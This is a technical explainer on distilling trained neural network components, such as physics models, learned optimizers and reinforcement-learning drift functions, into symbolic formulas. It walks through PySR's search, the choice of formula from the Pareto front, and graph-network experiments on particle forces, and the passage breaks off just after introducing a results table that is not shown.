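# Distilling neural network components into symbolic formulas

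## What does it mean to replace a trained network with a formula?

Symbolic distillation turns a trained neural network, or part of one, into a short equation or computer program. A researcher records the network's outputs for many inputs, searches for a formula that gives nearly the same outputs, and then uses the formula in place of the network. The main attraction is that people can read a formula, whereas a network is a long list of numbers that means little to a reader. Researchers have tried the technique on networks that model physical systems, train other networks, or supply part of a learning agent's objective.

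### A network is a function

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. The straight line y = ax + b is a function with two adjustable numbers, and fitting it to data means choosing a and b so that the line passes close to the points. A network works the same way on a much larger scale. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. With a few layers, the function can take almost any shape, but it needs many weights to do so.

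In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated moving bodies. One component of the network has three layers of 128 units, with 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 weights between those layers alone. The formula they fitted to one of the component's outputs has two constants.

A component of a trained network is itself a function. If a whole network computes f(g(x)), a researcher can run it on sample data, record the inputs and outputs of g, and study them while ignoring f. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* that this makes the search for a formula much smaller. Suppose that a search must try a billion candidate expressions to find f and another billion to find g. With only the raw data, it must find both at once, which makes 10^18 combinations.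 A trained network supplies the intermediate values, so the search can handle f and g separately and try about two billion expressions in all. Below, "teacher network" means the network, or part of a network, that the formula is supposed to imitate.

### Three kinds of component

A model of a physical system takes in the system's current state, such as the positions, velocities and masses of several bodies, and predicts a quantity such as the acceleration of each body.

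A learned optimizer takes in information about one parameter of another network and outputs how much to change it. Parameters are the weights and other fitted numbers, and training makes many small corrections to them. For each parameter, the computer calculates a gradient, the slope that shows how the error would change if the parameter rose a little. The classic rule subtracts a small multiple of that gradient from the parameter. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced this rule with a small network that takes in the gradient for one parameter and its own memory of earlier steps, and returns the update. The same network serves every parameter, with a separate memory for each.

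They trained it by meta-learning, which means training the learning algorithm itself on many tasks. They ran the optimizer on sample problems, summed the error over every step, and adjusted the optimizer's weights to reduce that sum. Later optimizers take more inputs. OPEN, which Goldie, Wang and colleagues use in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), receives twelve quantities per parameter, including six running averages of past gradients and a measure of training progress.

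A learned loss function takes measurements of an agent's behavior and outputs a score that training tries to improve. The most important case here comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Large changes to the policy tend to be risky, so many methods subtract a penalty for them, called the drift function. It depends on r, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A, the "advantage", which is how much better the action was than the policy's average.

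In PPO, a widely used hand-designed method, the penalty is max(0, (r − clip(r)) × A), where clip(r) limits r to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and A = 2, a ratio of 1.1 gives a penalty of 0, and a ratio of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Learned Policy Optimisation, another algorithm that Goldie and colleagues examine, replaces this expression with a network.

When a network is trained on a physical system, there is a law, in nature or in the simulator, that it may or may not have learned. Learned optimizers, loss functions and drift functions instead replace formulas that engineers used to choose themselves, and there is no law of nature behind them to recover.

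### Distillation and direct search

Symbolic regression finds the formula by searching over mathematical expressions for a short one that fits the data well. Unlike fitting a line, which assumes a straight shape and finds only the slope and intercept, symbolic regression must also find the shape. In symbolic distillation, the data come from the teacher network. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a software package that automates this process. It records a component's inputs and outputs, fits expressions of varying length, and replaces the component in the running network with the chosen expression.

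One could also skip the network and search for the formula directly, as Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) did for optimizers in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They started from AdamW, a standard hand-written optimizer, and randomly inserted lines, deleted lines and changed arguments in its program. To test each edit, they had to train a small network with the edited optimizer and measure the network's performance. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips.

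A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most were duplicates written differently, but 20,000 to 30,000 still had to be tested, and the whole effort used about 3,000 chip-days. The best programs had been tested only on small tasks, while the tasks of interest could be more than 10,000 times larger, so the researchers added rounds of testing on larger tasks.

The result, an optimizer called Lion, was good enough for Google to use in its search-advertising system, so direct search can work. But it takes a lot of compute because good programs are rare. When Chen and colleagues sampled more than two million programs at random, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

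Direct search takes even more computation in reinforcement learning, because each test requires an agent to act in a simulated environment for a long time. A graphics processor can run many copies of one network with different weights in lockstep, but it can't do this for programs with different structures. Goldie and colleagues left direct search out of their experiments for this reason.

Distillation makes candidate formulas quick to test. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, describe it as separating the tasks of finding a good rule and writing it down, which direct search combines. A network is better for finding the rule because gradients show how to adjust its weights in small steps, whereas a plus sign cannot gradually become a multiplication sign. Once the network works, the search for a formula needs only a table of its inputs and outputs. Goldie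 and colleagues generated artificial inputs, recorded the teacher network's response to each, and scored every candidate by its squared difference from those responses. Checking a candidate this way requires arithmetic but no simulation.

Distillation requires someone to train the teacher network first, and Goldie and colleagues note that meta-learning experiments can take thousands of TPU-months. The search also scores formulas by how closely they match the teacher network rather than how well they perform the task. Unlike a program found by direct search, which has at least worked at a small scale, a distilled formula is untested on the task until someone runs it.

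### Where the idea came from

Computers were searching for equations well before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. The best-known demonstration is Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They filmed laboratory devices such as a double pendulum, extracted the motion with tracking software, and had a program evolve equations to describe it. The program combined building blocks like addition and sine at random, kept the expressions that fitted best, and recombined them. After about 30 hours on 32 processor cores, it found the equation for conservation of energy for the double pendulum. It output about ten equations of increasing length, and the researchers chose among them by hand.

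Their claim to have used no prior knowledge of physics has been disputed. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that the published scoring rule, taken literally, gives every candidate equation the same score once a system has more than two variables. They argued that the search must have used a different rule, one that already included Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law. They also pointed to work on extracting equations from data as early as 1987. *Science*, which had published the original article, rejected their comment. The objection to the scoring rule is serious for the claim about physics, but it matters much less for the later work on neural networks, which used the same search program with an ordinary squared-error score.

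The other ancestor is the practice of training one network to copy another. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) traces it to Bucila and co-authors, who in 2006 trained a modest network to mimic a large collection of models, often with no loss of accuracy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the practice "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the data alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs.

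Hinton and colleagues thought researchers had been slow to try distilling one model into another because they equated a network's knowledge with the values of its weights. They proposed treating that knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". Their own students were still networks, but on that view a student could also be a formula.

In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues combined the two lines of work by applying Schmidt and Lipson's program to a component of a trained graph network (a network that represents objects and the links between them). In 2020, they turned this into a general method. Zheng and colleagues applied it to learned optimizers in 2022. That same year, as Goldie and colleagues recount, another group distilled a learned drift function by hand.

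### Why people want formulas

The first reason to replace a trained network with a formula is that people can read the formula. Cranmer and colleagues (2020) list as advantages that algebraic expressions are usually compact, have an explicit interpretation, and tend to hold up outside the data that produced them. Tan and colleagues add that a useful formula may be inexact on purpose. F = ma, for example, leaves out drag and relativity, and including them would make it slightly more accurate but much less clear.

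Another reason to replace a network with a formula is that formulas are easier to prove things about, though this advantage is easy to overstate. Reinforcement-learning theorists have shown that a certain family of methods has guarantees if the drift function is never negative, equals zero when the policy has not changed, and has zero slope at that point. Anyone who knows school calculus can check these conditions for a short formula. But a network can also be designed with them in mind, as the one in Learned Policy Optimisation was, so proofs about black boxes are possible if someone plans for them in advance.

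Memory can determine whether an optimizer is practical. The network of Andrychowicz and colleagues has two layers of 20 units, and each unit stores two numbers, so it needs 80 numbers for every parameter being trained, while AdamW needs two. For an image-recognition network with 23.5 million parameters, mid-sized by 2022 standards, that is about 1.9 billion numbers compared with 47 million. A short formula can also take less time to evaluate than a stack of large matrix multiplications. When Tan and colleagues replaced parts of one to seven layers of a language model with formulas, the model ran 2 to 19 per cent faster, but its predictions were somewhat worse.

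Another worry, less to do with engineering, is that machines now produce designs that work but that nobody understands, including their makers. Zheng and colleagues write that it is "never well understood" what rules learned optimizers have acquired. Goldie and colleagues connect this to safety, since it is easier to predict how an algorithm will behave in a new setting if people can analyse it. This matters more as automated search takes over more of the design work, and a formula looks like the natural remedy.

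### Four claims

The claim that a formula has replaced a network can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the formula matches the network's outputs. This is called fidelity and is measured as an error over some set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters because a formula can match the network closely on common inputs but poorly on rare ones.

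A stronger claim is that the formula performs the network's task. Testing this means putting the formula into the system and running it. An optimizer takes thousands of steps, each starting where the last one ended, so errors too small to notice in a table can accumulate. The formula can also outperform the network. In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, formulas distilled from a network predicted a chaotic system better than the network did, averaged over 200 new trajectories, because they did not copy it exactly.

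One can also claim that the formula is the true mechanism. For a network that predicts planetary motion, this could mean that the formula is the law the planets follow or that it describes what the network computes, and the two may differ. Tan and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which networks predicted planetary motion accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave force laws that changed from sample to sample and were not Newton's. For a learned optimizer, the claim can only mean that the formula describes what the network computes.

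The most ambitious claim is that the formula helps people understand the design. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that their equations still left them with the work of "justifying and giving words to their meaning", even though physicists already knew those equations. Chen and colleagues also had work left after the search that produced the Lion optimizer. It returned a program containing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, and they removed both when they simplified the program by hand for publication. A low fitting error cannot show whether a formula helps its readers understand the design. Better evidence would be, for example, that an engineer who has read the formula can predict where the optimizer will fail.

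## How is a formula extracted from a trained network?

Software such as SymTorch can record a component's outputs, search for a formula and replace the component with it, but the researcher must still make several decisions, some of which affect the resulting formula.

*Symbolic Regression*, a tutorial that also appears in Patrick Kidger's 2021 thesis, illustrates the process with two quantities, x and y. The rate of change of x is y/(1 + y), and the rate of change of y is −x/(1 + x). Kidger trains a network on recorded paths of x and y until it can predict how fast each is changing. He then treats the two equations as unknown and tries to recover them from the network.

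### Choosing a component and collecting data

The best components to distill have few inputs, because each extra input makes the search much harder. An extra output only adds one more search, because researchers usually fit a separate formula to each output. Kidger's network has two inputs and two outputs, so he needs two formulas.

Many components are far wider than this. A layer inside a language model takes in more than a thousand numbers. When Tan and colleagues distilled such layers, they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, using principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most and discards the rest. They then needed eight formulas per layer, one for each compressed output. At most settings, compression alone worsened the model's predictions about as much as compression and formulas together, so compression caused most of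 the damage.

Ordinary examples are the simplest source of data, and they contain the same mix of common and rare cases that the component receives in use. Kidger takes 2,000 points from his recorded paths and computes the network's output at each.

A trained network can also supply outputs for inputs that nobody has measured. In *The Degeneracy Distillery*, Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) trained networks to convert the parameters of a scientific model into new coordinates, each with a separate effect on the data. In a test with a known answer, they ran about 2,000 new parameter settings through the networks instead of reusing about 250 points from an earlier stage. They found this the most consistent way to improve the search for a formula.

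Tan and colleagues extended the idea to physics-informed networks trained on only ten data points. These networks are penalised during training whenever their output violates a known equation, such as the one for heat flow. Each network then generated extra points for the search, which recovered the exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator. Because the researchers had supplied the governing equations, the formulas were solutions to those equations, not new laws. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests a version without a supplied equation, in which a network trained on 10 per cent of a simulation generates a full data set for the search.

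Data generated by a network contain its errors, and networks are least reliable outside the range of their training data. Cranmer and colleagues point out that common networks compute functions made of straight pieces, which continue in a straight line beyond the data. If the true relationship is a curve such as 1/r², generating data from inputs outside the training range will push the formula towards the wrong shape.

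Sometimes no short formula fits a component on all inputs. Tan and colleagues' software can then use a method called SLIME to fit one around a single input. SLIME combines the nearest real examples with random points around that input, giving closer random points more weight. The resulting formula may describe the component well near that input but badly elsewhere.

### Preparing the variables and operators

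It helps to rescale variables before the search so that typical values are near 1, partly because very large numbers can exceed what the software can store. PySR, the search program inside SymTorch, stores numbers in a 32-bit format by default, according to PySR's *API Reference*, and the largest number this format can hold is about 3 × 10^38. The mass of the Sun times the mass of the Earth, in kilograms, is about 10^55, so any candidate formula containing that product overflows and gets an infinite error, even if it is correct. Measuring both masses in solar masses avoids this, and the researcher can convert the formula back afterwards.

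Rescaling also keeps the constants in a convenient range. When PySR randomly changes a constant, it multiplies or divides it by at most about 1.13 under the documented defaults, so getting from 1 to the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^−11, would take nearly 200 changes in the same direction. A separate fitting step can reduce that number, but it also works better from a sensible starting value.

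Researchers can also give the search useful combinations of variables. For pairs of particles, Cranmer and colleagues supplied the displacement Δx and the distance r as well as each particle's position. In two dimensions, writing r as √(Δx × Δx + Δy × Δy) takes eight symbols, while a ready-made variable takes one. This makes force laws much easier to find, but it also builds in the researcher's prior belief that distance matters. Units are another kind of prior knowledge. If the user supplies them, PySR adds a penalty, 1,000 by default, to any formula that breaks the rules of dimensional analysis, for example by adding a length to a mass.

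The researcher must also choose which operators the formula may contain. By default, PySR allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. SymTorch's default is addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential, and it counts sine and exponential as three symbols each to discourage their use. Cranmer and colleagues allowed powers, logarithms, comparisons and an "if" operator. They needed the "if" for a simulated force that switched off when particles came closer than a distance of 2, because no short combination of addition and multiplication could reproduce it.

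More operators mean more candidates to search, and they make it easier to build strange formulas that happen to fit. PySR lets users ban particular combinations, such as a cosine inside a sine.

### Counting the candidates

A search program stores each formula as a tree. For y/(y + 1), the division sign is at the top. One branch leads to y, and the other leads to a plus sign with y and 1 below it. Each symbol is a node, and the usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes, which is five here. The nodes at the ends of the branches, which hold variables and constants, are called leaves.

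Suppose the search may use four operators that each combine two things, and consider only formulas with exactly five leaves. Such a tree has four operators, for nine nodes in all. There are 14 ways to arrange the branches. There are 4^4 = 256 ways to choose the operators and, with v input variables, v^5 ways to fill the leaves. The number of formulas is therefore

14 × 4^4 × v^5.

With two inputs, there are 14 × 256 × 32 = 114,688 possible formulas, and with 20 inputs there are about 11.5 billion. Because ten times as many inputs means 100,000 times as many formulas, researchers work hard to find a component with few inputs.

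The count includes duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but leaves out constants. Allowing a constant as a third kind of leaf raises the total for two inputs from 115,000 to about 870,000. The program must then also find a good value for each constant. Doubling the number of operators to eight would multiply the count by 2^4 = 16.

Length has an even larger effect. PySR allows up to 30 nodes by default. With two inputs, four operators and no constants, there are about 2 × 10^19 trees with 29 nodes. A program can't try them all, so it has to choose which ones to test.

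### Why separable networks help

When a network computes f(g(x)), searching for f and g separately leaves far fewer candidates to test. If each function has N candidates, a search on the raw data must cover about N² pairs, because a correct g combined with a wrong f still gives bad predictions, and the error doesn't reveal that g is correct. Two separate searches cover about 2N candidates. With N = 114,688, that is about 229,000 formulas rather than 13 billion pairs.

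Cranmer and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity computed from five measurements at each of 100 time steps. The true rule adds the exponential of one measurement to the cosine of twice another at each step, sums the results over all steps, and squares the total. A direct search would have 500 input variables, and the full formula would contain 100 copies of the same small expression. But a network can apply one function g at every step, add up the results, and pass the sum to a second function f. The search for g then has five inputs and the search for f has one. By the five-leaf count above, reducing the inputs from 500 to five cuts the number of candidates from about 10^17 to 11 million.

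Extracting a formula only works if the network's structure matches the structure of the problem. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without suitable constraints may spread one relationship over several components, so that each computes only a part that has no simple formula. One remedy is to limit how many numbers a component can output.

Even when the structure is right, the intermediate value may not be the one a scientist would choose. If g doubles its output and f halves it, the predictions don't change, so training doesn't favor either version. In Cranmer and colleagues' experiments with forces, the recorded values were often mixtures of the force's horizontal and vertical components. A researcher has to allow for such rescaling and mixing when comparing a distilled formula with a textbook law.

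### How PySR searches

PySR uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. By default, it runs 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each.

PySR chooses which formula to copy by holding a tournament. It draws 15 formulas at random from a population and ranks them by score. The top formula wins with a probability of 98.2 per cent. Otherwise, the second-ranked formula has the same chance, and so on down the list. A weak formula occasionally wins, which is useful because it can be one change away from a good one.

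PySR then copies the winner and usually mutates the copy. A mutation might add a node, delete one, swap a plus sign for a multiplication sign, replace x with y, or adjust a constant. Under the default settings, about half of the mutation weight goes to rotations, which regroup part of the tree, as when a + (b × c) becomes (a + b) × c. Another 29 per cent goes to adding a node and 10 per cent to deleting one. In about 2.6 per cent of cases, PySR instead uses crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas. If one formula contains a good numerator and the other a good denominator, crossover can combine them in a single step.

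The program may accept or reject the changed formula, depending on its score. PySR counts its formulas at each level of complexity and favors the less common levels, which keeps short formulas from being eliminated while long ones improve. A score based only on error would favor long formulas, and a fixed penalty for length would need careful tuning.

A formula can have the right shape but the wrong constants. For example, y/(y + 5) has the same shape as the correct y/(y + 1), but at y = 1 it gives 0.17 rather than 0.5, so a search that scored it without adjusting the constants would probably discard it. PySR therefore occasionally holds a formula's shape fixed and improves its constants with BFGS, a standard method that uses slopes to decide how to change each number. It also simplifies formulas, for example by turning x + x + x into 3 × x, though it has only a few simplification rules.

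At the end of each round, some formulas migrate between populations. Separate populations let different kinds of formula develop without one early success taking over, and migration lets good formulas spread eventually. PySR also keeps a "hall of fame" of the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity, and copies some of these back into the populations.

A default run makes a few million mutations over 100 rounds. That would be more than enough to cover the 115,000 five-leaf formulas with two inputs if the search were limited to them, but it is a tiny fraction of the number of longer formulas. The search is random, so two runs on the same data can give different formulas unless the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing.

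### Other ways to search

A faster method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), is available if the researcher can guess which terms the formula contains. The researcher writes down a library of possible terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and y². SINDy assumes that the formula is a weighted sum of these terms, fits the weights, and pushes most of them to zero. This is close to ordinary line fitting, so it avoids the enormous search over formula shapes. But, as Tan and colleagues note, it can only return combinations of terms in the library. In Kidger's example, y/(1 + y) is not a weighted sum of the terms above, so SINDy could at best approximate it, for example by y − y² when y is small. To get the exact equation, the researcher would have to suspect the answer already and put y/(1 + y) in the library.

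Other programs use a neural network to guide the search. In Deep Symbolic Optimization, a network writes a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it receives the neighboring symbols in the formula's expression tree and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. The program fits the constants in the finished formula and gives the formula a reward between 0 and 1 based on its accuracy. The program adjusts the network to make the best few formulas in each batch more likely. Training on the best few, rather than on the average, makes sense because the researcher needs only one good formula.

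*New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (Kunjir, Popova and colleagues, 2026) compares Deep Symbolic Optimization with PyOperon, which uses a genetic algorithm and fits the constants of every candidate formula. The data came from exact theory rather than a teacher network but, like a teacher network's outputs, contained no measurement noise. For the force needed to stretch a polymer, PyOperon's formula had a maximum error of 0.05 per cent, and Deep Symbolic Optimization's had a maximum error below 0.15 per cent.

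Their test on factorials concerned the error in Stirling's approximation, a classic formula for large factorials. Mathematicians know that this error can be written as an infinite nested fraction. PyOperon had the headline result for accuracy, reducing the largest error by a factor of about 13,000 compared with the best classical formula. But Deep Symbolic Optimization recovered the true structure, finding the next two levels of the exact nested fraction.

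Language models can also propose formulas. In a typical system, the model writes candidate equations as short programs, a numerical routine fits their constants, and the next prompt includes the best candidates so far. The model's training data includes many scientific equations, so its candidates are much better than random ones. This also makes the system harder to test, because the model may reproduce a famous equation from its training data. Some groups have instead trained networks to turn a table of data directly into a formula. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) describes this approach in its survey of methods.

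### Choosing one formula from the list

PySR returns a list, known as the Pareto front, of the most accurate formula it found at each complexity. Longer formulas on the list have lower errors, so someone has to decide when extra accuracy stops being worth the extra length.

PySR gives each formula a score, which measures how much the error fell for each node added since the previous formula on the list:

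score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (complexity − previous complexity).

Here "loss" is the error on the data, by default the average squared difference. Cranmer and colleagues used the same idea with absolute differences. PySR's default rule first removes every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list. It then picks the one with the highest score among those left. Suppose the list contains four formulas:

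| Complexity | Loss | Score | Within 1.5 times the lowest loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | No |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.96 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 | Yes |

The lowest loss is 0.009, so the cutoff is 0.0135, and only the last two formulas meet it. The five-node formula scores ln(50)/2 = 1.96, because two extra nodes cut the error by a factor of 50. The nine-node formula scores 0.03, because four more nodes cut the error by only another tenth. PySR therefore picks the five-node formula. A user can also set it to pick the most accurate formula, here the nine-node one, or to use the score without the cutoff.

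The cutoff makes no difference here, but it matters in Kidger's example, which used the score without the cutoff. In a list that PySR printed a little over halfway through the search, the highest-scoring formulas are y/(y + 1.012) and −x/(x + 1.047), and both have the right shape. PySR's default rule would have rejected both formulas in that list. The first has a loss of 0.00062, which is above the cutoff of 0.00046 that the rule would have set. The rule would have chosen 1.076y/(y + 1.053) for the first equation and −1.246(x − 0.027)/(x + 1.219) for the second. When x is large, this second formula levels off near −1.25, while the true equation levels off at −1.

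The longer formulas match the network more closely because they also reproduce its errors. The network only approximates the true equations, and the search cannot separate the correct part of its output from the errors. A selection rule that requires a close match to the network can therefore choose a worse equation. The longer formulas would be better if the aim were to describe what the network computes.

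Tan and colleagues found something similar when they fitted formulas to a small language model's arithmetic. For adding, multiplying, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct equation was on the Pareto front, but the selection rule selected a longer one. For multiplication, it selected the product of the two numbers plus a correction involving a sine. They interpret the extra terms as systematic errors by the model. That may be right, but a flexible search can also fit a sine wave to errors with no real pattern, so such a term is worth testing on new inputs.

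Makinen and colleagues chose from the Pareto front using minimum description length. This method treats the data as a message containing the formula and the corrections needed to get from its predictions to the actual values, and selects the formula that makes the whole message shortest. A short formula that fits badly needs long corrections, while a complicated formula is itself long. Their version also adds to the length for each constant, and adds more if the constant must be specified very precisely.

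A simplified calculation shows how this differs from PySR's score. It leaves out the term for constants and counts the corrections as (n/2) × ln(loss), where n is the number of data points. If each node is one of seven symbols (four operators, two variables or a constant), it adds ln(7), or about 1.95, to the total. Going from five nodes to nine in the table above therefore adds 7.8, but it also reduces the corrections term by (n/2) × ln(0.01/0.009), or about 0.053n. With 100 data points, the reduction is only 5.3, so the five-node formula has the lower total. The nine-node formula has the lower total with 2,000 points, because the reduction is then 105.

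PySR's score would be the same in both cases, since it ignores the number of points. With laboratory data, more evidence can justify a longer formula. But a researcher can generate as many points as they like from a teacher network, and with enough of them, minimum description length will favor almost any extra term that helps copy the network. Makinen and colleagues partly address this by training several networks and measuring a formula's errors relative to how much the networks disagree, so a formula gains less from matching a detail that only some of them share.

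They also tried choosing formulas by performance on the network's training task, with no penalty for length. This usually gave better results on that task, an early sign that the formula closest to the network is not always the most useful.

### Putting the formula into the network

After SymTorch replaces a component with the chosen formula, the network can continue training because the formula is differentiable, like the network's own layers. SymTorch also removes the original component. If it only recorded the component's outputs and replaced them with the formula's, it would still have to run the component and would save no time or memory.

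The new formula rarely fits perfectly, and small errors in several formulas can add up. One remedy is to refit the formulas' constants to the original data. Cranmer and colleagues did this after replacing each part of their network. Kidger put his two formulas into the full model, ran 500 steps of gradient descent on the recorded paths, and rounded each constant to the nearest 0.01. The constants that were 1.012 and 1.047 in the halfway list were now exactly 1.0, so he had recovered the true equations.

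This step fits the formula's constants to the original data instead of imitating the teacher network. In Kidger's example, the network helped find the form of each equation, and refitting then corrected the slightly wrong constants. This works because a formula with the right form and only one or two constants leaves little room for error. If the form is wrong, refitting can improve the predictions, but the equation will still be wrong.

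The other remedy is to keep the formula fixed and retrain the network around it. Tan and colleagues did this for a simulated chaotic system. In their model, one layer compressed the data, a small network predicted the motion, and another layer expanded the result. The outer layers had adapted to the small network, so replacing it with formulas introduced errors, which further training of those layers reduced. Retraining can improve the whole system, but the surrounding weights may also come to compensate for a bad formula's errors. Good performance after retraining is therefore weaker evidence for the formula than good performance before it.

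### How reliable is the search?

No known method is guaranteed to find the best formula quickly in every case, and a proof by Virgolin and Pissis that symbolic regression is NP-hard suggests that none exists. Here, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that solved every case this quickly would also give quick methods for a huge class of other problems, which computer scientists have failed to find for decades.

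The proof uses a puzzle about whether you can reach an exact total by adding given numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 9 and 20, you can reach 44 (20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) but not 43. When there are many numbers and they are large, nobody knows a fast method that always works.

Virgolin and Pissis take puzzles that ask for a target number as a sum of copies of given numbers, and turn them into symbolic regression problems. If the target is 44 and the given numbers are 6, 9 and 20, the data set has one example, with those numbers as inputs and 44 as the output, and formulas may use only addition. Any formula that fits perfectly adds copies of the inputs to make 44, which solves the puzzle. A method that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

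Real searches also allow constants, and the constant 44 alone would fit the first example perfectly. To rule this out, Virgolin and Pissis add a second example in which every input and the output are zero. A formula that adds a constant can fit this example only if the constant is zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that their approach has a limitation and offers another proof, based on the problem of connecting points in a network using links with the lowest total weight.

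The result is about the hardest cases, and the proof uses data sets that no scientist would collect, so some searches are still feasible. For a formula as short as y/(1 + y), with three leaves, there are only 864 candidates if each leaf can be x, y or a constant, and a computer could try them all. For longer formulas, programs like PySR can miss the best one, and methods that guarantee finding it consider only a restricted set. A component may therefore have a short formula even if a search doesn't find one.

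Benchmarks give some idea of how often searches succeed. They use data generated from a known equation and test for exact recovery, meaning that the program returns that equation, up to algebraic rearrangement. The best-known benchmark, SRBench, published by La Cava and colleagues in 2021, covers more than 20 algorithms and more than 250 data sets, though only about half of the data sets have a known equation. Virgolin and Pissis report that Operon, the program underlying PyOperon, was best at finding accurate formulas, while another genetic algorithm, GP-GOMEA, was best at finding fairly accurate and short ones.

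Recovering the exact equation was harder. In the 2021 results, AI Feynman did best on data without noise, recovering roughly half of the known equations. It had some advantage because its developers had compiled most of those equations from physics textbooks. It did much worse on noisy data.

LLM-SRBench, which Shojaee and colleagues released in April 2025, tests systems that use language models. To make memorization less useful, it rewrites some familiar equations in unfamiliar forms and adds invented terms to others. It has 239 problems, and the best system at its release had an exact-recovery rate of 31.5 per cent. The language models tested dated from 2024 or earlier. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so this figure probably understates what such systems can do in late 2026.

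These rates don't carry over directly to symbolic distillation. A teacher network always gives the same output for the same input and can provide as much data as the search needs, which makes the problem easier than fitting noisy measurements. But its errors are smooth and repeatable, so they don't average out as random noise does, and a search can fit them with a longer formula, as it did in Kidger's example. Cranmer and colleagues also failed on some simulated forces whose equations they knew, mostly when they had not trained the network to pass compact information between its parts.

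## Can a physical law be read out of a network trained on physical data?

Researchers have recovered known physical laws from trained networks several times, mostly when the network's design nearly forced one component to compute the law. New formulas are rarer. The experiments below produced two, one for dark matter and one for cloud cover, and neither can be checked against a known true equation.

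### Particles and messages

Cranmer and colleagues started with simulations, so they knew the correct force laws in advance. They simulated four or eight particles moving in two or three dimensions under one of six forces: attractions that weaken as 1/r or 1/r², forces between electric charges, springs, damped springs, and a force that switches off at short range. They ran 10,000 simulations for each force and trained the network to predict each particle's acceleration from a snapshot of all the particles.

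They used a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and links every pair. It contains two smaller networks. The message network takes the properties of two linked particles, such as their masses, charges and positions, and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle. The node network then uses this total and the particle's own properties to predict the particle's acceleration.

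Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. To find a particle's acceleration, you calculate the force from each other particle, add the forces, and divide by the particle's mass. But the network is trained only to predict accelerations accurately, so its messages need not be forces.

### Why a message can be a scrambled force

Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument for what the messages must be if they are short enough. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass for now. Let V be the function that the node network computes. If a particle has one neighbor, which exerts a force f₁ and sends a message e₁, then V(e₁) = f₁. With two neighbors, the forces add, so V(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. Therefore

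V(e₁ + e₂) = V(e₁) + V(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the message contains as many numbers as the force has components, V is invertible, so each number in the message is a weighted sum of the components of the force.

In two dimensions, for example, the message could be (2Fx + Fy, Fx − Fy). The node network can recover Fx by adding the two numbers and dividing by three, and then get Fy by subtracting the second number from Fx. The predictions are the same as if the message had been (Fx, Fy).

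The weights can also depend on the receiving particle, because the node network takes in that particle's properties too. The message may then be an acceleration, with the receiving particle's mass already divided out. This happened with the three-dimensional 1/r² force, where the search returned

message ≈ (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) × m₂ / r³.

Here m₂ is the mass of the sending particle, and Δx and Δy are the displacements between the two particles. The r³ is correct, since Δx/r gives the direction and the remaining 1/r² gives the strength. The formula is missing the receiving particle's mass, m₁. It is also missing Δz, which can happen if Δz has a small weight in the mixture.

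If the message has more components than the force, V can't be inverted. A message of 100 numbers can include parts that the node network ignores or that cancel out, and the force may be spread across all 100 numbers.

### Keeping the messages short

Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network. The standard version had 100 numbers per message and no constraint. The bottleneck version had two or three numbers per message, matching the number of dimensions in the simulation.

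The L1 version had 100 numbers, but training added a penalty proportional to their absolute size, which pushed unneeded numbers towards zero. In the KL version, the message network output the mean and variance of a distribution for each number, and the network drew the number at random from that distribution. The penalty measured how far each distribution was from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a number carried no information, its distribution could match that curve and incur no penalty.

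They then took the numbers in the message that varied most (for KL, those with the largest penalty) and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the R² of this fit, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no relationship. "Yes" means symbolic regression on the message recovered the form of the force law.

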